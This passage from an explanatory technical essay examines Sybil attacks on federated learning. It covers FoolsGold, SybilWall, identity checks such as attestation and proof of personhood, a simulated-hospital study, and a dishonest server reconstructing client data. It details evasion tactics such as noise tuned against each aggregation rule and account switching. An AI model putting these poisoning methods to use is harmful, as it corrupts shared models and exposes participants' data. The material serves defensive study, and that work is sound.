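The server is a bottleneck for all these comparisons. FoolsGold took less than 1.5 seconds per calculation with 50 clients, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 pairs for 50 clients to about 12.5 million for 5,000. In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) confirmed that FoolsGold resisted Sybils far better than FedAvg on colour photographs. Their timing tests also showed the quadratic growth and used all the available memory.

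In a network with no server, each participant, called a node, trains a model, sends it to its neighbours, and combines their models with its own. A node with ten neighbours has 11 models, including its own, so it has to compare only 55 pairs, however large the network grows.

In decentralized learning, no node sees all the models. An adversary can attach its Sybils to different honest nodes, so that each node has at most one Sybil among its neighbours. Each Sybil then looks like a lone attacker, which is the case FoolsGold handles worst. Werthenbach and Pouwelse found that FoolsGold defended poorly against targeted attacks in such a network.

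Their alternative, SybilWall, keeps the similarity test but adds gossip, in which nodes pass on information they have received about others. A node can then notice that its one suspicious neighbour resembles a node elsewhere in the network. In tests on four datasets, SybilWall was the only method whose accuracy stayed consistent across the different attacks.

Adversaries with fewer Sybils succeeded more often against SybilWall than those with many. This removes the usual reason for creating Sybils, but the best remaining strategy is to use only a few. Exchanging models also weakens privacy, because every node receives its neighbours' individual models. A Sybil therefore sees what an ordinary server would see, including anything those models reveal about the data.

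### The need for a record

FoolsGold and FLDetector both require the server to read individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. Fung and colleagues list this access as an assumption, along with synchronous rounds, in which the server collects all updates before combining them. They also assume that at least one honest client has data for each class, since otherwise the model has no correct examples of that class to learn from.

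FLDetector cannot make a prediction for a client that has not taken part before. FoolsGold can work without a client's past updates by comparing the updates of a single round, but it then needs at least two Sybils in that round. If Sybils are 0.1% of the available clients and the server picks 100, about 9.5% of rounds include a Sybil, and 95% of those include only one. That Sybil keeps its full weight because no other client sends a similar update. When Sybils are 10% of the available clients, a round has ten on average, which gives FoolsGold many similar updates to compare. Similarity therefore helps most against large attacks, which are the ones that defeat the median and Krum.

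A typical phone takes part about once, so its total $H_i$ is a single update. Even where honest clients return regularly, Sybils can choose not to, and Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold only for Sybils that join and stay.

To estimate how much an adversary could gain, suppose each Sybil in the length-limited model above devotes half of its update's length to the common goal and fills the rest with random noise that changes every round. The noise largely cancels out in the server's totals while the common part accumulates, so after $T$ rounds under the same account, the expected similarity between two Sybils is about $T/(T+3)$. The table assumes that at least one honest client is not similar to any other client.

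| Rounds under the same account | Similarity between Sybils | FoolsGold weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0 |

Sybils that keep their accounts lose all influence by the fifth round, while those that switch to new accounts after every round stay in the first row and keep their full weight throughout training. In the health-records experiment, too, adding random noise to each Sybil's copy stopped FoolsGold from suppressing them.

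Real updates are messier than in this model, but the calculation shows how many accounts the adversary would need. Twenty Sybils that changed accounts after every round would use 20,000 accounts in 1,000 rounds. A script can open that many on a service with free sign-up, but not on one that requires a separate phone for each account.

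## Verifying identity before a client may take part

A server that requires a separate phone for each account checks who joins, regardless of the updates they later send. This can work where filtering or comparing updates fails, because an adversary can make its updates look however it likes but cannot forge someone else's signature. The protection then depends on whose signatures the server accepts and what the signers checked.

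### Why somebody has to vouch

In 2002, Douceur considered a computer that knows other participants only through the messages they send. To check whether two identities belong to different machines, it can run its own tests, rely on identities it has already accepted, or ask a trusted authority. He showed that only asking an authority works in a large network.

A convincing test has to be a task that one machine could not do for several clients at once. A server might send every client a puzzle that takes the weakest phone a minute to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within a minute. An adversary whose computer is 1,000 times as fast can still answer for 1,000 clients. In general, an adversary with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present $\rho$ identities.

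The server would also have to test all clients at the same moment. If it tests them as they arrive, even a slow machine can pass as any number of clients, one after another. Phones join a federation whenever they are charging and idle, so the server can't test them all at once. A storage test partly avoids this problem. The server gives each client a large block of random data and keeps asking for excerpts. But the block has to fill most of the client's storage, and few people would give up that much space on their phone for better keyboard suggestions.

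Accepting newcomers because existing members vouch for them is no safer. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an adversary with three accepted accounts can admit as many more as it likes. Even an adversary with no accepted accounts can gain multiple identities if members test newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest members and a newcomer needs ten vouchers, the adversary can take the tests of ten members at a time, use a new name for each group, and end up with 100 identities.

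A federation's central server coordinates the training, but if it identifies clients only through the network, it is in the same position as Douceur's computer and has no way to verify who they are.

The authority that verifies identity can be implicit. Douceur mentions a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates addresses. Another example is a platform that binds machines to keys built into their hardware. He warns that such protection can disappear when somebody changes the underlying mechanism for unrelated reasons. For example, a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the central allocation that the storage network relied on.

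A trusted authority can give the server information that no update contains. In the example of 19 accounts, even a server that saw all the data could not tell whether ten of the accounts belonged to ten people or to one. If the authority gives every person exactly one credential, the server can distinguish the two cases, because a single owner can show only one credential for all ten accounts.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybils completely. It adds that the certifying authority must ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing so. The available checks differ mainly in how close they come to ensuring one identity per participant.

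### From puzzles to passports

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bicycle. One person can solve any number of them in succession, a weakness Douceur identified in tests that are not simultaneous. If an adversary pays people $2 an hour and each puzzle takes ten seconds, 1,000 accounts cost less than $6. Software that can solve the puzzles makes the accounts even cheaper. The server also can't repeat the check during training, because phones train while their owners are not using them.

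Device attestation uses a signed statement about the phone instead of the puzzle. In *Project Florida* (2023), a system for running federated learning, a device must present a certificate describing its hardware, software and configuration before it can join. The system accepts verdicts from Google's Play Integrity service and Huawei's equivalent.

Google's federated learning system used attestation from early on. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* that they wanted phones to take part anonymously, which ruled out authenticating users. They relied instead on Android's remote attestation, which helps to ensure that only genuine devices and apps participate. They claimed only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. They also mentioned, but did not address, content farms that use many untampered phones to steer a model.

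Attestation therefore keeps out phone emulators, which DarkFed suggested for running fake clients, but not real phones controlled by an attacker. How much this helps depends on the size of the federation. The PoisonedFL experiments used one fake client for every five honest ones. At $25 a phone, the price that Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed, that ratio would cost an attacker $6,000 in a federation with 1,200 honest clients and $5 billion in one with a billion.

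A stronger check would prove that the client ran the right training program. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Intel's OpenFL, in which clients train inside sealed hardware and the server validates their code before using their updates. This suits institutions that have the right machines. On phones, such hardware is not widely available, and the code has to fit into apps that may be proprietary, according to *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024). Even a perfect proof would show only that the right program ran, and a Sybil may have invented the data it ran on.

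Attestation can also reveal who the user is. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) describes a way to avoid this by splitting the work between an attester and an issuer. The attester checks the device and limits how often it may take part. The issuer then provides a token for a particular use, and the servers that combine the data can verify the token without learning which device it came from.

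Such a limit would also restrict Sybils that change accounts to escape their records. In the earlier example, twenty Sybils that switched accounts after every round needed 20,000 accounts for 1,000 rounds. If each phone gets one token a day and the 1,000 rounds take two days, twenty phones can fill only 40 places, however many accounts they open. The drawback is that the server can no longer link a client's updates from round to round, so it cannot build the histories that FoolsGold and FLDetector use.

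An issuer of institutional credentials, such as a licensing board, checks that an organisation exists and signs a statement confirming it. An adversary then has to deceive or corrupt the issuer, or take over a real member. Hospitals lose little privacy this way, since they are already publicly licensed. But the rare-disease study that Huang and colleagues imagined could not require hospital licences, because its participants are anonymous patients.

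Proof of personhood gives each person one credential. An issuer might scan an iris and compare it with those already enrolled, or inspect a passport. It could also require everyone to attend meetings held at the same time, which meets Douceur's requirement of simultaneous testing because nobody can be in two places at once. Cryptography can let people prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof can include a code that is the same each time a credential is used in the same federation, so the server can detect repeated use without learning the holder's name.

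An adversary can still buy or borrow credentials from people who don't care what happens to the model. For a phone keyboard, the bigger obstacle is probably the effort that verification requires from users. They normally take part without doing anything, and many would drop out if they first had to visit a scanner.

| Check | What it establishes | What another client costs the adversary | What honest clients must do | Effect on anonymity |
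|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Somebody, or some software, solved a puzzle | Less than a cent in the example above | Solve a puzzle when signing up | None |
| Device attestation | The device and app are genuine | Another phone | Use a supported, unmodified phone | May reveal the device, unless tokens hide it |
| Institutional credential | An issuer recognises the organisation | A successful fraud, or a break-in at a member | Apply to the issuer | Members are known by name |
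| Proof of personhood | A distinct human being enrolled | Another person's cooperation | Undergo a scan, document check or meeting | Issuer may learn the identity, but the server need not |

### Ten simulated hospitals and up to fifteen Sybils

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested a design in which an issuer verifies each hospital and gives it a credential. In every round, a hospital sends its update to the server and records a digital fingerprint of the update on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A program on the ledger rejects fingerprints from anyone without a valid credential, and the server uses only updates that match an accepted fingerprint.

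The experiments used 546,028 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified patient records. Tertulino and colleagues divided the admissions unevenly among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a small neural network to predict which patients died in hospital. About 2% of patients died. In one of the random divisions, each hospital held between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions, and death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

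Training under attack lasted 50 rounds. Starting in round 10, the adversary added 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, which made up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of all participants. Each Sybil declared as many records as the average hospital. The server gave Krum and the trimmed mean the true number of Sybils, or the closest number each rule allowed, which favoured these two rules. The results are AUC scores, which here give the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

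In the simplest attack, all the Sybils sent the same list of random numbers. The plain average's AUC fell to 0.826 with two Sybils and 0.568 with five. The median's AUC stayed at 0.892 with five, but with ten the median gave every patient the same score, so its AUC was 0.500. Norm clipping still reached 0.880 with ten Sybils because their updates were much longer than honest ones. It fell to 0.435 with fifteen because the median update length, which it used as its limit, then came from a Sybil. FoolsGold stayed at 0.888 even when Sybils made up 60% of participants.

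Plain averaging after the identity gate scored 0.873 at every Sybil share, compared with 0.874 without an attack. This is slightly below the best results from median aggregation because plain averaging drifted during long training. Choosing the best round on separate validation data raised the score of plain averaging without an attack to 0.889.

The next table gives the results for the attack in which Sybils trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

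| Defence | Five Sybils (33%) | Ten Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Scores far below 0.5 mean the model learned the reversed outcomes and usually ranked survivors above patients who died. FoolsGold did well because the Sybils' shared goal made their updates similar.

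### How noise hides the resemblance

FoolsGold failed when the Sybils made themselves less alike. They took a common list of random numbers $v$, and each added random noise of its own. Two of them then sent

$$u_1 = v+\sigma\varepsilon_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2 = v+\sigma\varepsilon_2$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent lists of random numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Every entry of $v$, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

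To work out their cosine similarity, start with the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the model has $d$ parameters, the dot product of $v$ with itself is about $d$. Products involving independent lists are positive as often as negative and nearly cancel. In this model, which has 4,225 parameters, they typically add up to something like 65, compared with 4,225 for the common part. The dot product of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is therefore about $d$. The squared length of each update is about $d + \sigma^2 d$, since the noise adds to the length even though it adds nothing to the resemblance. The similarity is then

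$$\frac{u_1\cdot u_2}{\|u_1\|\,\|u_2\|} \approx \frac{d}{d(1+\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the similarity between Sybils falls from 1 to 0.5. The honest hospitals were more alike than that because they were all learning the same clinical patterns, so FoolsGold shifted weight from them to the Sybils. With five Sybils, their share of the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

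FoolsGold's running totals do not help if each Sybil keeps reusing the same noise, or if the part the Sybils share changes as often as the noise does. In both cases, the similarity of the totals stays at $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ however long training lasts.

The amount of noise that works best depends on the defence, as the results for ten Sybils show.

| Noise size $\sigma$ | Similarity between Sybils | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
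|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | Failed |

Krum fails when the Sybils' updates are identical, but a little noise is enough to separate them. The median performs better only when the noise is large enough for the Sybils' values to partly cancel. An adversary that knows the server's aggregation rule can choose the noise accordingly. The noise doesn't affect the identity check, which rejects the Sybils without examining their updates.

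### Members that turn bad

A client with valid credentials can still act dishonestly. Tertulino and colleagues also tested the identity check with no Sybils but with one or two corrupt hospitals that reversed the outcomes in their own records. They chose the largest hospitals, which carry the most weight in FedAvg.

| Defence | One corrupt hospital | Two corrupt hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and plain average | 0.746 | 0.411 |
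| Gate and median | 0.894 | 0.893 |

The three runs behind these averages differed widely. With two corrupt hospitals, the gate and plain average together scored 0.810 in one run and about 0.2 in the other two. The median was unaffected because it counts every hospital once, and two of ten are a small minority. The gate and median together also scored 0.893 against 5, 10 and 15 Sybils. The gate kept the Sybils from becoming a majority, which left only the corrupt members for the median to handle.

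That division of labour is the most useful result of the study. The gate's success against Sybils is less informative because it follows from the design. Tertulino and colleagues prove that no client without a credential can influence the model if the issuer is honest, the cryptography and the ledger work, and the server follows the protocol. The ledger program rejected all 15,785 fingerprints that Sybils submitted during training, which shows that the software enforces the rule. An issuer that approved ten fake hospitals would let the Sybils back in, and nobody tested how hard it would be to get that approval.

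The authors tested their own system and ran each condition only three to five times. Their model has about a thousandth as many parameters as McMahan and colleagues' next-word predictor. The ten hospitals were simulated by dividing one hospital system's records, so they may differ less than real hospitals would. The attacks were untargeted and fairly crude, so a more careful attacker might defeat the median with fewer corrupt members. Their version of FoolsGold left out the weighting by importance, which probably mattered little here because the noise affected every parameter.

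Hospitals are an easy case for identity checks because they already have licences, and Sybils are unlikely in a closed federation anyway. A federation of anonymous phones has no equivalent licences to check.

Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that a server checking ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils equally well without a blockchain, at negligible cost. At the prices they assumed, recording ten hospitals' fingerprints costs about $28 per round on the main Ethereum network, or $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The blockchain lets every member see who was admitted and when, without having to trust the server's operator.

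### When the server plants the Sybils

Clients also have a reason to care about identity checks, because secure aggregation protects a client only if enough of the others in the round are real. A dishonest server can fill all the other places with its own Sybils.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, showed that this also undermines distributed differential privacy, in which each client adds a small part of the noise and the total is large enough to protect everyone. With $M$ clients in a round, each adds noise with only $1/(M-1)$ of the variance it would need to protect itself alone. In a round of 100, the standard deviation of a client's noise is therefore about a tenth of what it would need.

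The server picks one target and fills the other places with Sybils, which send zeros and add no noise. It also alters the global model so that single training examples stand out in the target's update. The sum is then the target's update with only the target's own noise, and the server can extract images or text from it. The server needs only a few rounds for this and can train a useful model in the remaining rounds, which makes the attack hard to notice.

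In a test with 50 clients per round, the target held 20 small colour photographs. When the other 49 clients were Sybils, the server could extract 87% of the target's images individually, according to the paper's table (the text gives 95%). The share fell to 40% when nine of the other clients were honest, 13% when 29 were, and zero when 39 were. The extracted images were noisy, but the same image often appeared several times in the update, so the server could average the copies into a clearer one.

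Boenisch and colleagues regard the threat as realistic partly because Google researchers once added 189 Sybil devices to the federation that trains Gboard, where they took part alongside real users. In a round of 190, that many devices could take every place except the target's. The exercise shows that an operator can add Sybils to its own federation, but since the researchers worked for the operator, it does not show that outsiders could get as many devices past attestation. An operator may not even need phones, since it also runs the check that is supposed to exclude fake ones.

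Whoever issues client credentials has to be independent of the server, as a licensing board would be. Otherwise the server can register its own Sybils before training starts. Proofs that every client computed its update correctly do not prevent this, because the server can have its Sybils train properly and add the right amount of noise, and still subtract their updates from the aggregate.

Without an independent issuer, a client needs protection that holds even if everybody else is fake. It can add enough noise to protect itself, but this makes the model much less accurate. Eichner and colleagues propose that the server add the noise inside sealed hardware, running a program that outsiders can inspect. A phone encrypts its data so that only approved programs can read it, and it can verify beforehand that the result will be differentially private no matter who else takes part. The guarantee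 depends on the hardware being secure, and the design does not defend against physical attacks or attackers who infer secrets from timing and memory use.

Daly and colleagues report that Google now trains Gboard models on such a system. Phones upload encrypted training data, and training runs entirely in sealed hardware on Google's servers. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs that may process its data. Google designed the system for privacy, but it also means that an outside adversary's Sybils can only supply misleading data, as in centralised training.

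The new system also removes the advantage phones had from being available all day. In the old system, the server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. Over 38 days of training a Japanese model, the old system used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally often.

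The attestation that Daly and colleagues describe lets phones check the server. The server also needs some assurance about the phones, because in the design by Eichner and colleagues, the limit on how often a phone contributes relies on a log that the phone itself keeps. If attestation holds each phone to one upload, an adversary with 10,000 real phones full of invented messages would supply about 0.06% of a collection that size, and the phones would cost $250,000.
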